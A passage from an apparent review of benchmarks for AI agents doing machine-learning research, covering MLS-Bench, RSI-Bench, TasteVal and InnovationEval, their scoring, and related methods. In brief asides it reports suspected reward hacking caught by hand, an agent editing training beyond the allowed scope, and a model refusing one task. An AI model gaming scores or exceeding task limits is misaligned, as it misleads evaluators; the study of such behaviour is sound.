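Running more experiments did not lead to better results either. Qwen 3.6+ started about 13 training scripts per task and had the lowest overall score, while Opus 4.7 started about eight and had the highest. Many of Qwen's trials were small adjustments to one design. In one run, it wrote 36 scripts for the molecule task, all with the same basic network. Opus 4.7 typically tried three to seven designs, then focused on the best. With only seven agents tested, the pattern could reflect their general ability as much as how they used their trials.

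The overall score also has weaknesses. It is the average percentage improvement over the baseline, with no reference solution to set the top of the scale. Accuracy on the image-classification task roughly doubled, so that task accounts for almost half of Opus 4.7's total, while a large advance in forecasting would barely raise the score. Four of the tasks, including image classification, are also scored on validation data that the agents could use to compare their models, so selection may have inflated some of the best results. The five repeated runs give a good idea of how much an agent's results vary, but they can't correct for that bias.

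## MLS-Bench and RSI-Bench: changed losses and single-component tasks

PreTrainBench and 1GC-7RC limit compute, but an evaluator can instead change what counts as a good result. The score might depend on the worst case, or reward consistent answers to differently worded requests. MLS-Bench and RSI-Bench both contain such tasks, along with many that have ordinary scores.

A new formula does not always change the problem. RE-Bench's log(loss − 1.5) score affects how much credit an improvement earns, but the model with the lowest loss still scores best. A change of score matters more when it changes which model scores best.

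### How a new score picks a different winner

Suppose 90% of a speech recognizer's users have one accent and 10% have another. A developer has trained three models, with these losses:

| Model | Large group | Small group | Average over users | Equal weight for groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1.20 | **0.300** | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.314 | **0.45** | 0.62 |
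| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.50 | **0.50** |

Model A has the best average over users, 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 1.20 = 0.30, because the small group has a weight of only 0.1. Model B is best if both groups have equal weight. Model C is best if only the worst group matters, but it is much worse than Model A for nine users in ten.

Ordinary training minimizes the average, so it tends to produce something like Model A. To get Model C, the developer usually has to change the training loss as well.

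### Published methods for worst-case scores

The standard approach is distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for the least favourable mixture of data within some permitted range. If the range includes every mixture of the known groups, the least favourable one consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. Training then amounts to

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and *L*<sub>g</sub> is the average loss on group *g*. Researchers published a practical version for neural networks, group DRO, in 2019. It gives each group a weight *q*<sub>g</sub> and raises the weights of groups with high losses as training proceeds:

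$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

The constant η controls how fast the weights move. If η = 1 and the weights start at 0.9 and 0.1, one update with Model A's losses raises the small group's weight to 0.23. Two more updates with the same losses would raise it to 0.69. Developers use a much smaller η in practice, so the shift takes many steps.

Group DRO can fail when a large network fits every training example almost perfectly, because the training loss of all groups then falls close to zero and leaves nothing for the weights to correct. The 2019 work found that in this case the method needs stronger regularization (a penalty that discourages the network from fitting its training data too closely) or must stop training earlier. Group DRO also requires a group label for every training example. A 2021 alternative trains one model, then trains a second with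 extra weight on the examples the first got wrong, so it needs group labels only for choosing its settings.

Adversarial training applies the same idea to single inputs. Someone may change every pixel of an image by up to a small amount ε, and the classifier has to withstand the most damaging change δ:

$$\min_\theta\ \text{average over images of}\ \max_{|\delta| \le \epsilon} \ell(\theta, x+\delta)$$

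The usual method of adversarial training, from 2018, repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels in the direction that raises the loss, then trains on the altered image. MLS-Bench includes adversarial training as a task, and Lyu and colleagues supply the 2018 method, three later ones and ordinary training as baselines.

Two of the agents' submissions to the task show how close new entries can be to old ones. GPT-5.4 made the search also reduce the margin between the correct class and its nearest rival, and gave more weight to images with small margins. Experts on Lyu's team called it the most distinctive of five entries. Qwen 3.6 Plus kept the search from a published baseline and weighted each altered image by one minus the model's confidence in the right answer, so an image with a confidence of 0.9 counts for 0.1. Similar weighting has been used since at least 2017, so this was an adaptation. The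 entry was the worst of the five on handwritten digits and the best on two harder sets of images.

### Equal weight for unequal classes

Another MLS-Bench task uses training sets in which some classes have far more images than others, and test sets in which all classes are the same size. The agent has to design a rule that turns class sizes into weights in the training loss.

The obvious rule weights each class by the inverse of its size. If one class has 5,000 images and another has 50, each image in the small class counts 100 times as much. That can make training depend heavily on a few images. A rule from 2019 assumes that additional images of the same class become increasingly redundant, and gives a class of *n* images the weight

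$$w = \frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^{n}}$$

With β = 0.999, an image in the small class counts only about 20 times as much. Lyu and colleagues include both rules as baselines, along with a method that adjusts the model's class scores during training. An agent that can recall this literature has several solutions to choose from before it runs an experiment.

### A cap on the number of evaluations

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it in steps. Each step requires at least one run of the network, called an evaluation. MLS-Bench has tasks that cap evaluations at 5, 10 or 20, whereas early generators of this type used up to 1,000.

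Removing the noise amounts to solving a differential equation, and numerical methods for that are centuries old. A simpler equation shows the effect of the cap. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and always shrinks at a rate equal to its size. After one unit of time, its true value is 0.368. Euler's method uses one evaluation per step, while the midpoint method uses two but is more accurate per step.

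| Evaluations allowed | Euler's method | Midpoint method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.371 |

With ten evaluations, the midpoint method's error is about one-seventh of Euler's, but with two, Euler's method is slightly more accurate. The tighter cap changes which existing method is better, but it doesn't require a new one.

One such task asks for a faster way to generate a robot's actions, and the agent is supposed to change only the solver and the number of steps. The baselines use 100, 20 and 10 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the solver from the ten-step baseline and cut the steps to three. Lyu and colleagues describe this as a parameter sweep with no methodological novelty, which they say was to be expected when agents could edit so little. GPT-5.4's proposal was more ambitious, but it also changed how the robot's controller was trained, which was outside the spirit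 of the task.

### What an agent may change in MLS-Bench

MLS-Bench came out in May 2026 and has 140 tasks in 12 domains, including language models, robotics, protein science and causal discovery. Each task asks for one better component, such as a loss, an optimizer or a layer. The editable region is just large enough to hold every established strong method for the problem. Lyu and colleagues checked this by putting each baseline into the region and testing whether it reproduced its published performance. If it did not, they revised the task.

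To separate tuning from method, they keep settings common to all methods, such as the number of passes through the data and the batch size, within fixed ranges. Agents can change settings that are part of the method, such as the learning-rate schedule in a task about optimizers. Agents also receive instructions that tuning, adding capacity and making cosmetic changes to a baseline do not count as contributions.

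The separation is imperfect, because the score measures performance, not novelty. An agent can still tune the constants inside a known loss and receive credit for the gain. *AI4AI-Bench* similarly criticizes the score for mixing better execution with changes to how a model learns. It also objects that agents are given the component to change, so they never have to work out which part of a system needs changing.

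MLS-Bench tests each method in at least three settings, which may be different datasets, network designs or model sizes. In one simulated-robot task, the agent sees results for a walking and a running robot, but the evaluation also includes an unseen pole-balancing problem. The task score is the geometric mean over settings, which penalizes uneven results. A method that scores 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.50 but a geometric mean of 0.37, so it ranks below one that scores 0.45 everywhere.

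In a separate experiment, Lyu and colleagues hid one of three settings and used two heavier search procedures, one that evolves a population of programs and one that retrains the model on its own results. Scores on the visible settings held steady or rose while scores on the hidden one fell, which indicates some overfitting. In the ordinary runs, most agents instead narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar settings as they revised their methods.

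### Agents against human methods

In the main experiment, each agent could take 20 actions, including three test runs. It had the baselines' complete code and results. The table gives scores out of 100 for the first test and the final submission, followed by final scores in two domains.

| | First test | Final | Optimization and theory | Trustworthy learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human method | – | 42.6 | 41.3 | 45.6 |
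| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 | 50.1 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 | 42.9 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 | 45.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 | 27.7 | 26.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 31.2 |

The best baseline on any one measure scores 50, but the human average is lower because one method is rarely best on every measure and in every setting. No agent matched that average overall, although three did in optimization and theory. None did in trustworthy learning, whose eight tasks include adversarial training, privacy and resistance to corrupted labels. This may mean that unusual objectives are harder for agents, but eight tasks are too few to establish it. Agents also did badly in domains with ordinary scores, such as forecasting.

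An agent that copied the best baseline in every task would have scored 42.6, more than any of the five models. The instructions prohibited copying, so the models' lower scores largely reflect what they lost by trying to invent something. On four tasks, Lyu and colleagues asked for good engineering instead of a new method. The three weaker models improved, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same.

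Giving agents more information or freedom helped little. Web search, detailed derivations of the baselines and textbook theory, tested separately, brought modest gains, no larger than those from ordinary revision. On five language-model tasks, agents could replace two of their three full-size training runs with many small ones. Only GPT-5.4 did better with this option, so the other models probably chose their small experiments badly or read too much into the results.

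The submissions mostly recombined the baselines. Those whose code resembled the stronger baselines tended to score higher, especially among the weaker models. Experts found that truly new components were rare and usually came without a reason to expect them to help. Combining existing methods could still be worthwhile. In the simulated-robot task, Qwen 3.6 Plus blended two known normalization methods and had the clearest gains of the five agents.

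Newer models have closed much of the gap. Kimi (2026), the Moonshot team behind Kimi K3, published scores in July for MLS-Bench-Lite, a 30-task subset. Claude Fable 5 scored 49.9, Kimi K3 48.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol 46.2. These scores are not directly comparable with the 42.6 for human methods, which covers all 140 tasks, and the models ran in different agent software. But an agent that matched the best baseline on every measure would score roughly 50. So the finding that agents usually fall short of published methods applies to the models of early 2026, but probably not to the strongest current ones.

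### RSI-Bench: three unusual objectives

*RSI-Bench* v0.1 lists 110 tasks in 15 domains, three of them only planned. An agent improves a weak starting method on visible data, and a separate offline program then runs the result once on hidden data. According to the benchmark's website, unnamed experts wrote the tasks, and there appears to be no accompanying paper. Most tasks have only a one-line description, so they are better evidence of what evaluators can ask for than of what agents can do.

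One task asks an image editor to give consistent results when users word the same request differently. Its file name includes "worst case", so the score probably depends on the least successful wording. Suppose one editor scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three wordings of a request, and another scores 0.6 on all three. The second has the better worst case, even though its average is lower (0.6 against 0.7). A simple solution is to have a language model rewrite every request in a standard form before the editor receives it. If the rewriting works, the editor gets the same input each time, and the task can be solved without a new image-editing method. Because an editor that never changes the picture is perfectly consistent, the evaluator also has to reward correct edits.

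In another task, the agent fits a solver that generates images with ten evaluations. The task is similar to the capped tasks in MLS-Bench, and the same numerical methods apply.

A third task asks for improvements to a ReAct agent on the tasks where it scores worst. ReAct, published in 2022, has a language model alternate between reasoning and action. If the evaluators chose those tasks in advance, as the description suggests, the objective is easier than raising the lowest score across all tasks. Suppose a change moves the agent's scores on three tasks from 20, 30 and 80 to 70, 70 and 40. The average on the two tasks that were originally weakest rises from 25 to 70, but the lowest of the three scores rises only from 20 to 40.

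*Environments for Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* includes a leaderboard called RSI-Exam 0.1, which seems to come from the same project, since its design and several of its tasks match. Averaged over 88 tasks, Opus 5 scores highest at 0.464, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.433. Without scores for single tasks, we can't tell from these averages how agents handle unusual objectives.

### Does a changed loss remove the known solutions?

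Changing the objective usually only changes which known solution is best. In the speech example, the developer who switches from scoring models by their average to scoring them by their worst group already has the best model and only has to calculate a different column of results. An agent can do much the same by trying several published methods and keeping the one that scores best under the new objective. There are already methods designed for worst groups, small classes, adversarial inputs and limited evaluations.

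Lyu and colleagues admitted only problems that already had established methods to MLS-Bench, so the benchmark can't show how often a changed score leaves solvers without a published method. A score that an evaluator makes up may have no literature, but a solver can often break it into familiar parts. In the paraphrase task, for example, rewriting the requests turns a consistency problem into ordinary editing.

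Choosing a method well still matters a great deal. In *AI4AI-Bench*, agents had four hours to improve the training code of ten research projects, and a language model classified what they changed. Of 263 submissions, 141 changed only things like training length, settings or model capacity. The other 122 changed how the model learns, such as by adding a new loss or source of supervision. These 122 submissions averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest, on a scale where the original code scores 0.1. Stronger agents made such changes more often, so their general ability accounts for some of the difference.

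The largest gains came from imitation learning, a decades-old method. One project used reinforcement learning to train a model to solve puzzles, and its original code solved 17% of the test puzzles. Several agents instead generated puzzles with known solutions, trained the model to imitate the best moves, and reached 100%. To do this, they had to recognise that imitation learning suited the problem better than the reinforcement learning they were given.

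Published methods are more likely to fail under a changed score when the evaluator also withholds something they need. Group DRO cannot run without group labels, and the 2021 alternative needs some labels to choose its settings. If an evaluator scores the worst group but never reveals the groups, neither method works as published. A solver could try to find the groups by clustering similar examples, as researchers proposed in 2020. However, the solver would have to adapt that method to the data and could easily find the wrong groups.

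## TasteVal: tasks written so that known solutions do not carry over

MLS-Bench includes only problems that have established methods. For TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn instead wrote eight tasks from scratch, aiming for problems on which a known solution scores badly unless someone reworks it. They published the results in October 2026 but kept the tasks secret. Outsiders know only that the tasks involve text and images and cover topics such as choosing training data, training and fine-tuning language models, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts.

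TasteVal measures experimental research taste, the ability to design experiments and interpret their results for a problem someone else has chosen. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six runs per task. They also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task. Models and experts had the same budget of 40 H100-hours.

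### Six criteria and three checks

Each task has to meet six criteria:

- **Uncontaminated.** Nobody has posted a solution, and a method that works on a related problem does not score highly if a solver transfers it "naively".
- **Saturation-resistant.** Even the strongest expert result leaves a great deal of room for improvement. For most tasks the ceiling is theoretical, such as the lowest loss that the data permits.
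- **Realistic.** The task resembles work that leading AI laboratories do.
- **Continuous.** The score is a number on a scale, with no pass mark.
- **Non-trivial expert scores.** An expert with one H100 can far exceed a naive baseline within the 40 hours.
- **Diverse.** The tasks together cover many topics.

The first criterion combines the two weaker meanings of "novel", but the word "naively" makes it loose. A task can meet it even if a published method, after some adjustment, solves much of the problem. A stricter criterion would be hard to meet without making the tasks less realistic, because the closer a task is to what laboratories do, the more of the literature applies to it.

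Jaffe and Sherburn enforce the criteria with three checks. They compare the written specification with the criteria before building anything. They then run agents on the finished task and look for undeserved scores, technical faults, broken rules and signs that the task is too easy. Finally, a person tries to cheat the scoring code and then to solve the task honestly. A task that fails a check is revised or discarded.

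The trial runs give some protection against easy transfer, since the agents can search the web and will probably try the obvious recipes. A more direct test would be to run the best recipe for the nearest familiar problem, unchanged, and publish its score beside the expert's. Publishing that score would disclose little about the task. Jaffe and Sherburn report no such scores, so readers must largely trust that the eight tasks meet the criterion.

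### An example: choosing text in nine languages

Jaffe and Sherburn have published only one task in full, and they decided not to use it. The solver selects and orders 500 million tokens from a pool of about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. A script trains a language model with 33.5 million parameters on the selection in that order. The score is the model's mean cross-entropy loss on hidden text, with each language counting equally.

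Developers of language models choose training text all the time. This version adds several constraints:

- The network, the tokenizer and the training script are fixed, although the solver can set the learning rate, batch size and a few other values.
- All the text has to come from the pool. The solver may delete lines or words, tidy spaces, change capitals and repeat documents, but may not rewrite or translate anything.
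- Any public model may rate or sort documents, but none may write text for the selection.
- The hidden text is cleaner than the pool, which contains menus, cookie notices, spam and machine translations.

The pool also has more than 100 times as much Chinese as Zulu (1.47 billion tokens and 12 million), yet lowering the loss by 0.1 counts the same in either language.

### Which known methods apply

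Cleaning the pool is the part with the most published help. *FineWeb2* (2025) provides public code for filtering web text and removing duplicates, designed to adapt automatically to any language. The hidden test text in the example task comes from the FineWeb2 collection, so a solver can clean the pool with the same kind of process. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) reports that developers commonly start with rules that need little computing, then remove duplicates, and run a trained quality classifier last because it needs the most computing. According to *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), removing duplicates consistently improves models and makes them memorise less.

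The compute budget limits the size of the model a solver can use to rate the whole pool. At two operations per parameter per token, a 600-million-parameter model would need about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about four hours on an H100 at 40% of its top speed. A 7-billion-parameter model would need about 49 hours, more than the whole budget. The usual workaround is to have the large model rate a sample, then train a small, fast classifier to imitate its ratings.

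There is also a standard rule for dividing the 500 million tokens among languages. If *n*ᵢ is the amount of text available in language *i*, its share of the selection is

$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}}$$

The selection has the same proportions as the pool when α = 1 and gives every language the same amount when α = 0. Developers of multilingual models have used values in between since 2018. The table gives the resulting amounts, in millions of tokens, for five of the nine languages.

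| Language | Pool | α = 1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0 | Passes through the pool at α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1,470 | 146 | 85 | 56 | 0.04 |
| German | 1,210 | 120 | 80 | 56 | 0.05 |
| Turkish | 95 | 9 | 37 | 56 | 0.6 |
| Basque | 38 | 4 | 28 | 56 | 1.5 |
| Zulu | 12 | 1 | 20 | 56 | 4.6 |

Equal shares match the score, which weights the languages equally, but they require the solver to repeat the Zulu text between four and five times. Researchers found in 2023 that repeating text up to about four times is nearly as good as having new text, and that the benefit then drops off, so Zulu would be slightly past that point.

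The order of the documents also matters, because the script does not shuffle them. By default, it lowers the learning rate over the last 400 steps, which cover the final 52 million tokens (each step uses 256 sequences of 512 tokens). Several developers of large models save their best text for this phase, and a solver could do the same.

### What the solver still has to find out

These methods can conflict. If a strict filter removes half of the Zulu text, giving Zulu an equal share would mean repeating the remaining 6 million tokens more than nine times, well beyond the range where repetition is harmless. The solver can accept dirtier Zulu text, more repetition or a smaller share for Zulu, and no paper gives the best compromise for this pool.

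Findings from other models may not hold here either. More than half of this model's parameters are in the table of token vectors, which leaves about 14 million for everything else. A network that small may benefit less from varied text than the larger ones in the literature, or be harmed less by repetition.

The solver can settle such questions by experiment. Suppose moving 10 million tokens from German to Zulu lowers the Zulu loss by 0.05 and raises the German loss by 0.01. The mean over nine languages then falls by 0.04/9, or about 0.004, so the move is worthwhile. The division is best when no further move helps. A training run takes about 10¹⁷ operations, or roughly four minutes at 40% of an H100's top speed, though a model this small would probably run less efficiently. The budget allows dozens of trials, but a difference of 0.004 could easily be smaller than the noise.

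A solver who ran FineWeb2's code on the pool, and changed only the settings needed to give each language an equal share, would be using a published recipe almost unmodified and would very likely beat a random selection by a wide margin. Nobody has published results for this task, so this result may or may not count as a high score. Jaffe and Sherburn don't explain why they left the task out of the benchmark, and the eight secret tasks may well be harder to solve from the literature.

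### One model designs the experiments and another runs them

A model could do well on such a task just by writing code quickly and without errors. To separate that skill from research taste, Jaffe and Sherburn divide the work between two agents. The model being tested acts as the Researcher, which proposes experiments and interprets the results but never writes or runs the experiment code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiments. The human experts use the same Coder, and it is not told whether an instruction came from a person or a model.

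In the published example, the Researcher starts by requesting a simple baseline selection. The request specifies equal shares of unfiltered text, what to do when the Zulu and Basque run out, the random seed for mixing the languages, and the figures to report back. Before the Coder sees the request, a monitor, which is another language model, rejects it if it contains code or is so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The Coder then builds the selection, trains the model and writes a report. A second monitor sends the report back if it contains test scores or suggestions about what to try next.

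This arrangement could hold a model back, because the Researcher sees only the reports. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by letting Opus 4.8 do both jobs. It did about equally well, with a compute multiplier (the benchmark's main measure) of 0.80 alone and 0.84 with the jobs divided. Working alone, it made about three times as many training runs and cost about half as much. The test covers only one model, which writes code well. A weaker programmer would presumably do much worse without the Coder.

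### The compute multiplier

The compute multiplier compares how much GPU time an expert and a model need to reach the same score:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU-hours the expert needs}}{\text{GPU-hours the model needs}}$$

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare times at the lower of the two final scores, which for a weak model is its own. OpenAI's o1, for example, has a multiplier of 0.07, so an expert would need only about 7% of its budget, or under three hours, to match its final score.

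The next table shows selected results. The last column gives the final score without accounting for time, scaled so that the naive baseline is 0 and the expert is 1.

| | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best human expert | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
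| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

A multiplier of 2.3 means that Opus 5.5 reaches the expert's 40-hour score in about 17 hours. After the full 40 hours, Opus 5.5 had improved on the baseline by only 14% more than the expert. The lead looks larger in time than in score because progress slows late in a run, so a small difference in score can correspond to many hours.

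The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multipliers on single tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 also refused one task, but its multiplier on the other seven is 2.25, so the refusal hardly changes the result. The figure is also partly indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and then convert the result to human terms. They do this because a direct comparison could not measure how far a model exceeds the expert's best score.

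The human standard is demanding. For each task, it is the best of at least two attempts, whereas the models' figures are averages over their runs. Each expert had also spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant literature. However, the experts could not use AI to design experiments, which most researchers now would do. An expert run cost about $9,100, compared with $282 for a run by Opus 5.5.

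The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that. Growth in the final score has not accelerated, and the score still doubles about every 14.6 months. Recent models have therefore become much faster at reaching good solutions, while the quality of the solutions has risen at the same pace as before.

People still handled noise better. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

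### Tuned, Composed, Modified or Invented

To find out where the solutions came from, Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 submissions into four classes. These resemble METR's classes for speedrun ideas, with one added for combinations of known parts. The examples in the table are made up for the nine-language task.

| Class | Definition | Example | Share of human submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
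| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe or obvious standard approach | FineWeb2's filters with a better learning rate | 20% |
| Composed | Combines known parts in a new way, each used essentially as published | The same filters, the α rule and the best text last | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one known part | A filter that becomes less strict as a language runs out of text | 8% |
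| Invented | Has at least one structural part that does not exist in the literature | A way of choosing text with no published counterpart | 0% |

The 540 submissions came from 18 models, 30 from each, split equally among the model's worst, middling and best runs. The model had marked each submission as final. The labeling model classed none of them as Invented. It also looked at about 1,600 experiments, including failed and rejected ones, from the most successful runs and found no inventions.

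Better runs relied less on single recipes. Among runs with a multiplier below 0.5, most submissions were Tuned, and above that level most were Composed. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no model had more than one Modified submission in 30. This pattern fits the claim that known solutions do not carry over easily, since solvers who stuck to one recipe mostly did badly, but it does not prove it, because weak models tend both to stick to one recipe and to make other mistakes. One in five human submissions was also Tuned, and Jaffe and Sherburn do not break down the human scores by class.

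A high score also does not show that a model had an original idea, because no expert used an original component to reach a score of 1. A model can match or exceed the expert by choosing and combining published techniques well, as Opus 5.5 evidently did. TasteVal's tasks seem novel enough to require this skill without requiring a new idea.

For the same reason, the absence of inventions is weak evidence that models cannot invent. People did not invent anything under these conditions either, and 24 human runs are too few to estimate how often they would. If one human run in ten produced an invention, there would still be an 8% chance of seeing none in 24. The conditions also discourage invention. With only 40 hours on one GPU, a solver who only wants a high score will sensibly choose methods that other researchers have already debugged over an untested idea.

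Some evidence suggests that reading more of the literature helps on these tasks. In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to produce 200,000 tokens of reasoning and other output before it could wait idly for a running experiment. It searched the literature much more widely than the ordinary version and used its compute about 1.38 times as efficiently (interval 0.86 to 2.18), though the gain could be due to chance. The extra thinking also led it to write down predictions and set conditions for stopping bad experiments, which may have helped more than the reading.

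### How far to trust a model's labels

Claude Fable 5.0 assigned the novelty labels and could search the web and take up to 100 turns per submission. Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed suspected reward hacking by hand, but they describe no similar check on the labels.

Other research gives reason for caution. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested six language models as judges of research ideas. Changes to the set-up, such as telling the judge that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel, reversed its verdict on more than half of identical pairs. Ai2's summary of the study, *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, adds that neither access to the literature nor extra reasoning helped consistently. Fable 5.0 had both, but it may be more stable than the six judges, which were all older models.

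The likely direction of the errors is less clear. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that models avoid both calling an idea "not novel" and giving it the highest ratings. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports a bias toward "medium novelty", even when a model's own reasoning supports a different verdict. If Fable 5.0 has the same bias, some submissions labeled Composed or Modified were really Tuned, and one or two may have been inventions. But Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that model judges rated research questions written by models as highly novel, while human experts preferred the questions behind real papers. A judge with that bias would overcount inventions, which makes a count of zero more convincing.

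Fable 5.0 only had to look for each component in the literature, whereas these judges had to rate how original an idea seemed. Searching for precedents should be more reliable, but it favours the lower classes, because a long search will find some precedent for almost anything. Even Muon, the speedrun's best original idea, builds on older methods, so a strict labeler might have called it Modified. The zero is best read as "no ideas without close precedents". The comparison between people and models is more reliable than the individual labels, since the same standard applied to both.

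### Hiding the metric

In the main experiment, the Researcher always knew how its work would be scored and could see a validation score after each submission. Laboratory researchers often have no such score and must decide how to measure progress. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made "messy" versions of four tasks. They removed the validation set, the validation scores and the scoring function, and told the Researcher only that a hidden score existed.

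For the nine-language task, a change like this could hide the fact that all nine languages count equally in the score. A Researcher who assumed that languages count in proportion to how much text they have would give Zulu about 1 million of the 500 million tokens and do badly on a ninth of the score. Without feedback, it might never notice. Jaffe and Sherburn say they kept enough information in the descriptions that success would not depend on luck.

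| | Multiplier with the metric | Multiplier without it | Share that remained | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% | 19–104% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% | 13–110% |

Both models lost about half of their multiplier or slightly more. Both intervals include 100%, so neither drop is statistically significant, and four tasks were probably too few to show a clearer result. The human experts worked only on the normal versions, where they could see the metric. They would probably have done worse without it too, so the lower multipliers understate how well the models would compare with people who also couldn't see it.

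In almost every run, both models built their own test. Opus 4.5 usually set aside part of its training data, but scores on that part often predicted the hidden score poorly. If the hidden text differs from the training text, as it does in the nine-language task, such a test can favor solutions that do poorly on the hidden text. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data looked like and chose public datasets to match.

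## InnovationEval: what agents do with and without the published method

TasteVal's designers tried to write tasks that no published method fits. Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye reported in October 2026, instead gives agents an ordinary task, which is to find a way to train a language model that beats a strong baseline. A good answer had been public since January 2026, but some of the models had finished training before it appeared. Comparing them with models that had the answer gives a rough idea of how much a published method helps an agent.

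### The method to be matched

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). SDPO is a post-training method, so it improves a model that can already predict text. It works on problems that a program can check, such as coding exercises.

The usual method for such problems, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question. A program gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes an answer's tokens more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. If one answer in four is right, the average is 0.25, so every token of the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and every token of the wrong ones has −0.25. If a wrong answer is a program with one bad line, training therefore penalizes all its lines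 equally. If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

SDPO uses more of the available information:

1. The model writes several answers to a question.
2. The checking program returns feedback in words, such as an error message. If one of the answers was right, the others receive it as a sample solution.
3. The same model reads the question again, this time with the feedback. In this role it is called the teacher. It does not write a new answer, but recalculates how likely each token of the old answer was.
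4. Training moves the model's original probabilities towards the teacher's.

Each token now has its own advantage:

$$A_t = \ln \frac{p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{question, feedback, earlier tokens})}{p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{question, earlier tokens})}$$

In one example from the paper, a model is asked for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*. Its answer uses `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the model gave the plus sign a probability of 0.8 before the feedback and 0.1 after it. The plus sign then has an advantage of ln(0.1/0.8), or −2.08, while a token with a probability of 0.95 both times has an advantage of zero. Training therefore corrects the part of the answer that caused the mistake, and it can do so even if every answer was wrong.

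On 131 programming problems, the accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 27.9% to 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO and to 48.8% with SDPO. Most of SDPO's parts were already known. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's probabilities, dates from 2015. By 2024, researchers had applied it to a model's own answers, with a stronger model as the teacher. Hübotter and colleagues replaced the stronger model with the same model given feedback. By METR's definitions for the speedrun, SDPO would probably count as adapted, so an agent could have matched it without a wholly original idea.

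### Models that had not seen the paper

Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyze the results and decide when to stop. In one set of Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, each run took about six hours on four GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. The agents' budget was fairly generous by comparison, enough for about 125 such runs.

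On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar elapsed times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. If the full gain were the 7.6 points between GRPO and SDPO on the programming problems, these shares would be about 2.7 and 1.1 points. Even this small improvement seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to.

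Fable 5's method did not improve performance. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), this result may understate the model's ability, because Anthropic deliberately limited what it can do in frontier AI research. Fable 5 still had the best result of the 18 models in Prime Intellect's experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun, where agents could make progress by combining and tuning familiar ideas.

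### Models that knew the answer

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and both showed signs of memorizing its details. Epoch AI also reran Fable 5 with the text of the paper.

| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 35% of the gain, or 15% after adjustment |
| Fable 5 | None | No gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorized | Best score of any model, but below SDPO's |
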